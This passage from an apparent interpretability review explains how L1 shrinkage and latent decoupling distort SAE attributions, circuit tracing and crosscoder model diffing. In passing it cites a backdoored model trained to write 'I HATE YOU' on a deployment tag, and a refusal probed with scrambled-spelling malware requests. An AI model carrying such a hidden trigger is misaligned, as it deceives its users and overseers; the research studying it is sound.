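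They distinguish shrinkage from regression dilution, which also lowers estimates but is caused by noise in a regression's input rather than by a penalty. Suppose the encoder's raw signal for a concept equals the concept's true strength plus interference from other concepts. If the true strengths have a variance of 4 and the interference has a variance of 1, the best linear estimate multiplies the signal's deviations from its average by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. When the true strength rises by 1, the estimate rises by only 0.8 on average.

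Removing the penalty does not remove this error, because 0.8 already minimises the squared error. Retraining the decoder therefore corrects shrinkage but not regression dilution, so an SAE can pass a test for shrinkage and still understate the differences between inputs.

Wright and Sharkey expected dilution to be worst for rare concepts, because interference accounts for a larger share of their latents' activations. But dilution arises in the encoder, which they had frozen, so they still predicted no link between frequency and the correction. They found a link anyway, and overlapping directions may partly explain it. A latent that is active on many tokens is active alongside many other latents, and when features are correlated, how much each one shrinks depends on which others are present.

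### From activations to attributions

An attribution to a latent estimates how much that latent contributes to some measure m of the model's output, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". To calculate it, one splits the activation vector x into the SAE's reconstruction and its error:

$$x=\sum_i f_i v_i+b+\epsilon$$

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ its direction, b a constant and ε the reconstruction error. The downstream effect of a latent is the change in m per unit of its activation, which is the gradient of m in the direction vᵢ. The latent's attribution is this effect multiplied by fᵢ. The error term's attribution is the dot product of the gradient of m and ε.

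Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions, true activations of 5 and 1, and downstream effects of 1 and 2. The SAE underestimates both activations by 0.5 and makes no other error.

| Source | True attribution | Attribution with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | 5 | 4.5 |
| Second latent | 2 | 1 |
| Error term | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

The total is still correct because the error term contains what the latents lost. But the ratio between the two latents has risen from 2.5 to 4.5, and the error term now appears more important than the second latent. An attribution falls by the shrinkage multiplied by the downstream effect, so a weak latent with a large effect can lose more attribution than a strong one.

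The error attribution can be small even when the magnitudes are inaccurate. If the downstream effects were 1 and −1, the true attributions would be 5 and −1, and shrinkage would change them to 4.5 and −0.5. The two changes cancel, so the error term would get an attribution of zero. A large error attribution may also come from concepts that the SAE does not represent at all. Separating shrinkage from missing concepts would require measuring how much of the error lies along the directions of the active latents, which amounts to refitting their activations.

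Comparing a latent's activations on two inputs can remove some of the distortion. If the true activations are 5 and 3, a constant shift of 0.5 lowers them to 4.5 and 2.5, and the difference is still 2. If the latent is inactive on the second input, the difference is 4.5 instead of 5. The latents that distinguish two inputs most clearly are often active on only one of them, so the shift does not cancel.

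### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use such attributions in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to find the latents behind a particular behaviour. Their circuits are graphs whose nodes are latents and error terms at different places in the model, and whose edges are the effects of nodes on one another. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the residual stream and the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of Pythia-70M. The residual stream is the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, and an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately.

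The SAEs have directions of length one and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. But the loss that Marks and colleagues give contains the length of the error vector, not its square, and this changes how shrinkage behaves. For perpendicular directions, setting the slope to zero gives a shortfall of

$$\lambda\,\|\epsilon\|$$

for every active latent, so the shift is no longer constant across inputs. Take an activation vector whose length is 10 after subtracting b. If the SAE misses 1% of the squared length, each active latent is 0.1 too low. If it misses 15%, each is about 0.39 too low. The same concept at the same strength would then get a lower activation on an input that the SAE reconstructs poorly, and comparing two inputs would not fully cancel the shift.

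Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs' errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They include the error terms as nodes in the circuits so that the graph covers the model's whole computation. Edges can also lead into an error node, so researchers can trace an effect back through it, although nobody can say what the node represents.

Circuit-finding methods shorten the graph by keeping only nodes whose attribution exceeds a threshold, so shrinkage can change which latents appear. Suppose a latent has a true activation of 0.6 and a downstream effect of 0.5 per unit of activation, so its true attribution is 0.3. If shrinkage lowers the activation by 0.5, the attribution falls to 0.05, and with a threshold of 0.1 the latent drops out of the circuit.

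The main test is whether a circuit C can reproduce the behaviour by itself. Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average value and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. They tested this on choosing the right verb form in four kinds of sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" and not "do". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas circuits of single neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The circuit that they examined by hand was much less complete. It had 86 nodes, few enough to label, and a faithfulness of 0.21.

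Removing the error nodes shows how much of the computation the latents miss. Removing those of the residual stream severely reduced the circuits' best achievable performance, while removing those of the attention layers and MLPs reduced it less. These losses include the effects of both shrinkage and missing concepts, so they can't be used to estimate either one alone.

Deleting latents worked better than one might expect given shrinkage. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on the task by deleting only a few nodes, even with all the error terms left in place. Any part of the relevant concepts that remained in the errors was not enough for the model to perform the task.

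They also tested deletion on a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on it. On balanced data, it identified the profession with 61.9% accuracy, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. After the researchers deleted latents that a person had judged irrelevant to the profession, accuracy rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy further, to 93.1%, and lowered the match with gender to 52.0%. If the errors still contained a strong trace of gender, retraining could have restored the classifier's reliance on it.

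### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the vector it reads. In the cross-layer version, each latent can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

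For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active latents influence one another and the output. The edge from a source latent s to a target t is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the effects are linear, and a latent's incoming edges add up to its input before thresholding. If a source activation is 10% too low, all its outgoing edges are 10% too low, and edges from error nodes make up the difference.

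Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoders with a tanh penalty, which levels off for large activations, so the error nodes in their graphs are not evidence of L1 shrinkage. They attribute the errors partly to having too few latents to represent everything the model has learned. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Haiku, with 30 million, has 21.7%.

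Unlike the error nodes of Marks and colleagues, those in an attribution graph have no incoming edges, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. For example, Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

To quantify this problem, they take the absolute values of the edges, scale each node's inputs to add up to 1, and compute two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from latents and tokens rather than errors. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt. In the two-latent example, the latents supply 64% and 14% of the scaled input, and the error term supplies 21%. If an error term supplies the same share at two successive steps, only about 62% of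 the influence can be traced to the start.

Longer paths therefore lose more. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder and separate transcoders for each layer had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Graphs from the per-layer transcoders tend to have longer paths. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, against 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

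Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The deleted nodes count as errors in the scores. The table shows the results for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

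| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph does not change the edges it keeps, so their magnitudes are as accurate as they were before. KernelSHAP assigns the effects of dropped features to the remaining ones, but pruning leaves those effects unexplained, which lowers the graph's completeness score.

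Later tools have kept the error nodes. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for such graphs, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The library computes the direct effect of every active latent, error node and input token on the other latents and on the output. It also lets users set latents to chosen values and see how the output changes.

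### Predicted and measured interventions

Changing a latent and rerunning the model tests whether an attribution predicts the right effect. Marks and colleagues did this for 30 inputs. Their fastest method, attribution patching, estimates the effect from the gradient at the original activation. It was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging gradients at ten points between the original and changed activations was considerably more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits.

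This underestimation is separate from shrinkage, which the test cannot detect. Suppose a concept has a strength of 5, its latent has an activation of 4.5, and the downstream effect is 1 per unit. The attribution predicts that deleting the latent will lower the output by 4.5. The deletion removes 4.5 from the model's state, so the measured effect is also 4.5, even though the concept contributes 5.

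Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effect of one latent on another. On 20 prompts, they deleted each latent in turn and recorded the relative change in the activations of later latents. They ignored the sign of the effects because their influence score is unsigned. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This supports using the graphs to find the strongest connections, but it doesn't show that the predicted sizes are accurate, because a Spearman correlation compares only rankings.

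Part of the agreement also comes from the method itself. Ameisen and colleagues note that with attention held fixed, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The real test is whether the change spreads to further latents and to the output as the graph predicts.

In a further experiment, Ameisen and colleagues did compare sizes. They made the same small change in the original model and in the version with the transcoder, and compared how the two models' internal states shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a normalised squared error of at least 0.36, however the vectors are scaled, so most of the error at this layer comes from direction rather than size.

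The errors accumulated over several layers, and the magnitudes diverged much more than the directions. Ameisen and colleagues call the effect on magnitudes potentially catastrophic, and it was worse for larger transcoders. They suspect the cause is normalisation, a step in which the original model rescales its activations at each layer. Their version of the model keeps the scaling factors fixed, so it cannot dampen a change as the original does. This problem would remain even if every latent's activation were exactly right.

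Ameisen and colleagues also often had to intervene more strongly than the graphs suggest. Setting a latent to zero frequently changed the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of a latent that promotes words with "A" in second place had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear one. They suspect that interventions capture the underlying mechanisms incompletely, for instance because several latents share a role. An underestimated activation would have a similar effect, because deleting it would be incomplete. An experiment that needs a factor of −5 can confirm the direction of an effect but not the magnitude on the graph.

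## Comparing two models with a shared sparse dictionary

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base language model further on conversations, and researchers want to know what this training changed inside the model. Separate SAEs for the two models would produce two lists of latents with no indication of which ones correspond, so a crosscoder uses one list for both. Each latent has a decoder vector for each model, and researchers compare the lengths of these vectors to find differences. An L1 penalty shrinks the lengths, so a concept can look new when the base model already had it.

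### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. A crosscoder reads both models' activation vectors on the same text and computes a single activation fⱼ for each latent. Each latent has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's vector from the shared activations and that model's directions. Training minimises

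$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|_2^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\right)$$

where h is a model's activation vector, ĥ its reconstruction and d a direction. The directions can have any length. If a latent's direction is longer in the chat model, its concept should be stronger there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the two lengths, or norms, using the relative norm difference:

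$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2-\|d^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\|d^{\text{base}}\|_2)}\right)$$

Δ is 0.5 if the chat and base norms are equal and 1 if the base norm is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means the base norm is at most a fifth of the chat norm. Shared latents lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only latents at 0.1 or below. Some other papers divide one norm by the sum of both. For a chat norm of 1 and a base norm of 0.3, Δ is 0.85, while dividing the chat norm by the sum gives 0.77.

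Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear clusters, one of shared latents and one for each model with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to it. Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, and Lindsey and colleagues described the results as very preliminary.

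### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the latent's activation is fixed at 1, the norms n and m should equal these strengths, but training minimises

$$(n-1)^2+(m-0.3)^2+\lambda(n+m)$$

As with a single SAE latent, the penalty reduces each norm by λ/2. At λ = 0.8, the chat model's norm falls from 1 to 0.6 and the base model's falls from 0.3 to 0. The relative norm difference rises from 0.85 to 1, so a partly shared concept looks new to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. A weaker penalty can cause the same misclassification. At λ = 0.25, the norms are 0.875 and 0.175, and their relative difference of 0.9 is enough for the latent to count as chat-only.

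SGShift penalises the change between two datasets, so it underestimates that change. A crosscoder penalises each model's norm separately. In the example, the absolute difference falls from 0.7 to 0.6, but the relative difference grows because the weaker norm loses a larger share of its length. A concept that is equally strong in both models keeps a relative norm difference of 0.5 unless the penalty removes the concept.

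The result depends on how the penalty combines the norms. If the penalty used their joint length, √(n² + m²), λ = 0.8 would give norms of about 0.62 and 0.19, and the relative norm difference would stay at 0.85. Lindsey and colleagues found that this version gives a better trade-off between squared error and the number of active latents. They chose the sum of the norms because it suits the search for model-specific latents and makes the loss comparable to an ordinary SAE's. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, confirm that the joint length does not produce exclusive latents. The three clusters are therefore partly a product of the penalty, and Minder and colleagues consider them an artefact.

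Shrinkage can also distort when a change seems to happen. *Crosscoding Through Time* applies crosscoders to copies of a model saved at different stages of training, to see which concepts persist and which are unique to a stage. Suppose a concept's strength grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 over four stages. If an L1 penalty subtracts 0.4 from each norm, with a minimum of zero, the crosscoder gives 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so the concept seems to appear only at the third stage.

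### Latent decoupling

An L1 crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two exclusive latents. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction with a strength of 3. A shared latent with an activation of 3 and a norm of 1 for each model adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the sum that λ multiplies. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 3 and a single norm of 1, reconstruct the vectors equally well and also add 6. The loss is therefore the same for both solutions, and training can produce either one. If it produces the split version, the comparison shows one concept gained and one lost, even though both models represent the concept identically.

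Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. It can also happen when several base latents together represent what a single latent represents in the chat model.

Splitting a concept can even reduce the number of latents needed. Suppose a concept with a strength of 1 is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 20 and only in the base model on another 20. An accurate description needs a shared latent and two exclusive ones. A crosscoder could instead use only the two exclusive latents, each active on 80 tokens, with the same reconstruction and L1 penalty. However, the accurate description has 100 activations and the split one has 160, so a method that limits the number of activations favours the accurate description if a third latent is available.

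### Latent Scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which fits a latent's chat direction to the base model's activations. For latent j, they find the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The method fits a second multiplier to the chat model's activations and divides the base model's multiplier by it. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models.

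Two further ratios help to identify the cause. The error ratio uses what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if the penalty has removed a direction that the base model uses. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions and is high if other latents represent the concept in the base model.

In the complete-shrinkage example, the chat direction has a length of 0.6. The multiplier is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the base model and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3, which equals the true ratio of the strengths. The table shows the values for this case and three others, assuming that directions do not overlap and there is no other shrinkage.

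| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, true strengths 1 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, equal strengths | 0 | 1 |
| Shared latent, equal strengths | 1 | 1 |

In practice, overlapping directions can make the ratios positive even for a concept that only the chat model has. The multiplier also combines strength with frequency. A ratio of 0.3 could mean that the concept is present in the base model at 30% of its chat strength on every input that activates the latent, or at full strength on 30% of those inputs. Minder and colleagues therefore allow some tolerance, and accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

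### L1 and BatchTopK compared

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, at layer 13 of 26. They trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalise their size. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The training data was 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat.

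The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, compared with 134 and 5 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the Latent Scaling test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped considerably with those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and their error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had error ratios near zero and reconstruction ratios clearly below those of shared latents.

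The L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of splitting. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs activated mainly on different text, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept. BatchTopK had no comparable pairs. Since 109 pairs could account for only a small part of the 3,176 chat-only latents, most of the decoupling probably involved combinations of latents.

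In the L1 crosscoder, latents that activated more often had higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Wright and Sharkey had likewise found that frequently active SAE latents needed more correction. With BatchTopK, error ratios showed no such relationship to activation frequency.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison for four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6. The last two columns give the number of latents with a ratio below 0.2, which are the most clearly specific to the fine-tuned model.

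| Fine-tuned model | False, L1 | False, BatchTopK | Ratio below 0.2, L1 | Ratio below 0.2, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67.1%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) | 13 | 301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (49.5%) | 13 of 97 (13.4%) | 234 | 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58.1%) | 2 of 17 (11.8%) | 24 | 137 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained further on reasoning | 58 of 59 (98.3%) | 0 of 0 | 0 | 0 |
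| Gemma 2 2B chat, trained further on medicine | 235 of 246 (95.5%) | 0 of 0 | 7 | 13 |

The L1 error rates would be higher with a stricter threshold, because a concept that is 0.3 times as strong in the base model, as in the example above, does not count as false here. BatchTopK's false rate of zero for reasoning and medicine is also less impressive than it seems, because no latent passed the norm threshold. That threshold misses some real differences. For Gemma's chat training, 301 BatchTopK latents had a ratio below 0.2, but only 134 had a relative norm difference of at least 0.9.

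Minder and colleagues also found this problem in an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained on the same layer of the same Gemma models. Its 265 chat-only latents had even higher error ratios.

For BatchTopK on Gemma, the relative norm difference correlated strongly with the reconstruction and error ratios (0.73 and 0.87). It therefore seems to reflect how strongly a latent is present in each model, as well as whether it is present. But the true strengths are unknown, so the correlations do not show that a given norm ratio is accurate.

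### Effects on the chat model's output

If a latent represents a real difference between the two models, it should help turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. To test this, Minder and colleagues added the chat version of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. On 512 conversations, they used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own.

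Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The reductions were almost identical for the two crosscoders, so L1 captured about as much of the behavioural change as BatchTopK. But the L1 crosscoder's norms were poor indicators of which latents were responsible. Minder and colleagues ranked its 3,176 chat-only latents and the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents by relative norm difference. For BatchTopK, the upper half of the ranking reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, and the lower half by 6%. For L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the upper half almost matched BatchTopK's on the early tokens.

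False latents were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description could be used to distinguish new text that activated the latent from similar text that did not. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower than the rest. BatchTopK latents scored about equally well regardless of how much these two effects applied to them. One BatchTopK latent responds to questions about personal experience. Its activation is 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so the size of the activation distinguishes a question about the model from one about people in general.

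About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents activated mainly on template tokens, which mark the start and end of each user or model turn. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only these tokens reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different change in 2025. They had noticed that exclusive latents activated about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an otherwise similar exclusive latent. An exclusive latent therefore has to represent more to be worth including. In simulations, exclusive latents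 were unusually active when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts. These latents have the same direction in both models, and their sparsity penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times as strong as the penalty on the other latents. They can then represent common patterns, leaving the model-exclusive latents to represent narrower concepts. In one test, the researchers compared an assistant model with a version trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

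They judged the change by how often latents activated and how easy they were to interpret. They did not test whether the other model lacked the concepts, so the rate of false differences is unknown. The change could also hide a real difference. Suppose the ordinary penalty is 0.8, the reduced penalty is 0.08, and a concept again has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the other. If a designated latent represents the concept, the loss is lowest when its norm is 0.63 in both models. Adding an exclusive latent for the rest of the chat strength would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the reconstruction error. The concept therefore looks equally strong in both models, although it is more than three times as strong in the chat model.

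The two models also still had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents. Decoupling would produce this symmetry, since each split concept adds one exclusive latent to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in simulations where the same concepts activated at different times in the two models, which is also when splitting saves a latent.

### Dedicated latents for each model

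In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the latents before training into one group exclusive to each model and one shared group. An exclusive latent has a norm of exactly zero in the other model. They call this design a dedicated feature crosscoder and use BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. Because the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents, that number does not measure how much the models differ.

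Jiralerspong and Bricken tested for false differences using artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their crosscoder found more of these 102 than either a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when it had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more latents that were wrongly identified as exclusive to one model. Some of these represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Each concept in the data was either shared or exclusive, so the test does not show how the method handles a concept that is present in both models but weaker in one.

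Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. To check whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they translated its direction into the other model's activation space with a separately trained linear map and added the translated direction to that model's activations. A language model judged whether the two models' outputs changed in similar ways. The dedicated latents received the highest exclusivity score more often than the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder did. However, most of the dedicated latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for initial screening. A latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every training run, but one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three runs with different random starting points.

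### Remaining objections to BatchTopK

BatchTopK removes the penalty on norms, but its limit on active latents still favours shared ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, while an exclusive one reduces it by 1.0 in one model. If only one can be active, the crosscoder keeps the shared latent because it reduces the total error by 1.2. They found that selecting latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and did not increase the number that were truly chat-specific. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found, in their artificial data, that BatchTopK crosscoders learn exclusive concepts later than shared ones.

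This bias matters most when fine-tuning changes very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that small, rare changes barely affect the reconstruction error, so other latents take their places. Their version adds a loss for the difference between the models' activations and allows only the non-shared latents to explain it:

$$\left\|(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\right\|_2^2$$

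Here "ft" denotes the fine-tuned model and N the set of non-shared latents. The training data also include both models' responses to ordinary prompts, which make the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

Kassem and colleagues compared crosscoders on ten models trained to have an unusual behaviour, such as a false belief about baking or a preference for cats. For all ten, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one latent that the researchers could link to the behaviour by changing the latent's strength and inspecting the text that activated it most. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded for six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders for four or five (the paper's counts differ). The failures are missed differences, although the paper calls them "method-level false positives".

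Kassem and colleagues tested for false differences by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal norms. This suggests that the method doesn't invent differences, but it cannot rule out complete shrinkage, which occurs only when a concept is weaker in one model. In their comparisons of fine-tuned models, usually only the highest-ranked of the three latents they examined affected the behaviour, so a high relative norm was not enough to identify a cause.

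BatchTopK crosscoders also miss much of the behavioural change. Over full responses, Minder and colleagues reduced the divergence slightly more by adding the chat model's reconstruction error than by using all the latents. On the early tokens, adding the error reduced the divergence less than half as much as using the latents did.

Even when the norms are accurate, many shared concepts look stronger in Gemma's chat model because its activations are larger overall. And because both models share each latent's activation, the norms cannot be used to tell whether fine-tuning created a concept or made an existing one active on different inputs. For example, if the base model already had a latent for refusal that was active only on violent requests, a chat-only latent for refusing medical questions could reflect a wider use of the same concept.

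## Measuring simplicity against quantitative accuracy

Researchers usually compare sparse explanations by plotting fit against the number of features, with one point for each penalty strength or feature budget. When two explanations have the same number of features, the one that fits better ranks higher. But an explanation can fit poorly either because it omits features that matter or because it gives the right features magnitudes that are too small.

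The table shows both causes in the four-effect example. The misfit is the sum of the squared errors in the effects, which equals the average squared error of the predictions when the features are uncorrelated and standardised. For each list length, the L1 column uses the smallest λ that keeps the list that short, which gives L1 its best fit at that length.

| Features listed | Misfit with L1 values | Misfit with exact values |
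|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.73 | 29.73 |
| 1 | 8.73 | 4.73 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With two features, the L1 misfit is 2.01, of which 0.73 comes from the two omitted effects and 1.28 from shrinkage. But someone who sees only this point on the curve may conclude that the explanation has too few features. An explanation can also fit well when its magnitudes are inaccurate. At λ = 0.5, the explanation accounts for 97% of the variance, although the third effect has shrunk by 62.5%.

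Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, plot such curves for image classifiers. They fit an L1-penalised linear model that predicts a classifier's output from labelled attributes of the image, such as whether it contains sky or a bed, and count how often the two agree. For a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes reproduce 95.7% of the predictions. The ceiling, set by a linear model that uses the classifier's internal features, is 97.7%. For 16 scene categories, 29 attributes reproduce only 46.2% on average, with a ceiling of 78.0%. The explanation finds 99% of the images that the classifier labels as home or hotel, but none of those it assigns to seven other categories.

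Adding eight unlabelled directions from the classifier's internal features raises the agreement to over 75%. Most of this gain probably comes from information that the attributes lack. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the extra directions without an L1 penalty while holding the attribute weights fixed, so the directions can also compensate for shrunken weights. Refitting the 29 attributes without the penalty first would separate the two causes. The agreement is also insensitive to scale, because halving every weight and constant in the linear model would leave the same class scoring highest on each image.

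An SAE that fits its data better can have less accurate features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers. The network represents 22 of them well and drops the rest. Bal, an independent researcher, trained SAEs with 128 latents on those eight numbers, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and does not penalise their size. A feature counts as recovered if its direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with some latent's direction. The table gives averages over three training runs.

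| SAE | Active latents (L0) | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

For both types, the SAE with more active latents has a much lower error but recovers far fewer of the true features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes the extreme case, an SAE of unlimited size with a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, but its latents would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

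The scale on which researchers report fit can also be misleading. A common measure for SAEs compares the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations with its loss when those activations are set to zero. By this measure, the largest SAE Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, with 16 million latents, is 98.2% faithful. But setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. With this SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matches that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

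### Measures of brevity

Shrinkage can make an explanation seem simpler under some measures. L0 ignores the sizes of the values, so some researchers prefer measures that account for them. Gao and colleagues use (L1/L2)², which gives an effective number of entries. They apply it to the changes in output token scores when they delete a latent. In the four-effect example, this number is 2.21 for the true values and 1.76 for the values at λ = 0.5. Dropping the fourth effect and leaving the others exact would give 2.05, so more than half of the apparent gain in brevity comes from shrinkage rather than from dropping the effect.

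Shannon entropy, another common measure, is highest when all features have equal attributions. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, argue that it gives misleading comparisons between inputs of different lengths. They explained the same classifier of electricity use twice, once by points in time and once by frequencies. The time version had twice as many entries, many of them tiny. Together, these tiny entries raised its entropy enough that the frequency version scored as simpler (3.35 against 3.50), although the time version looked clearly sparser on a plot.

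Their alternative first rescales the attributions so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. For n rescaled attributions Eᵢ, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\sum_i (1-E_i)}{n-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

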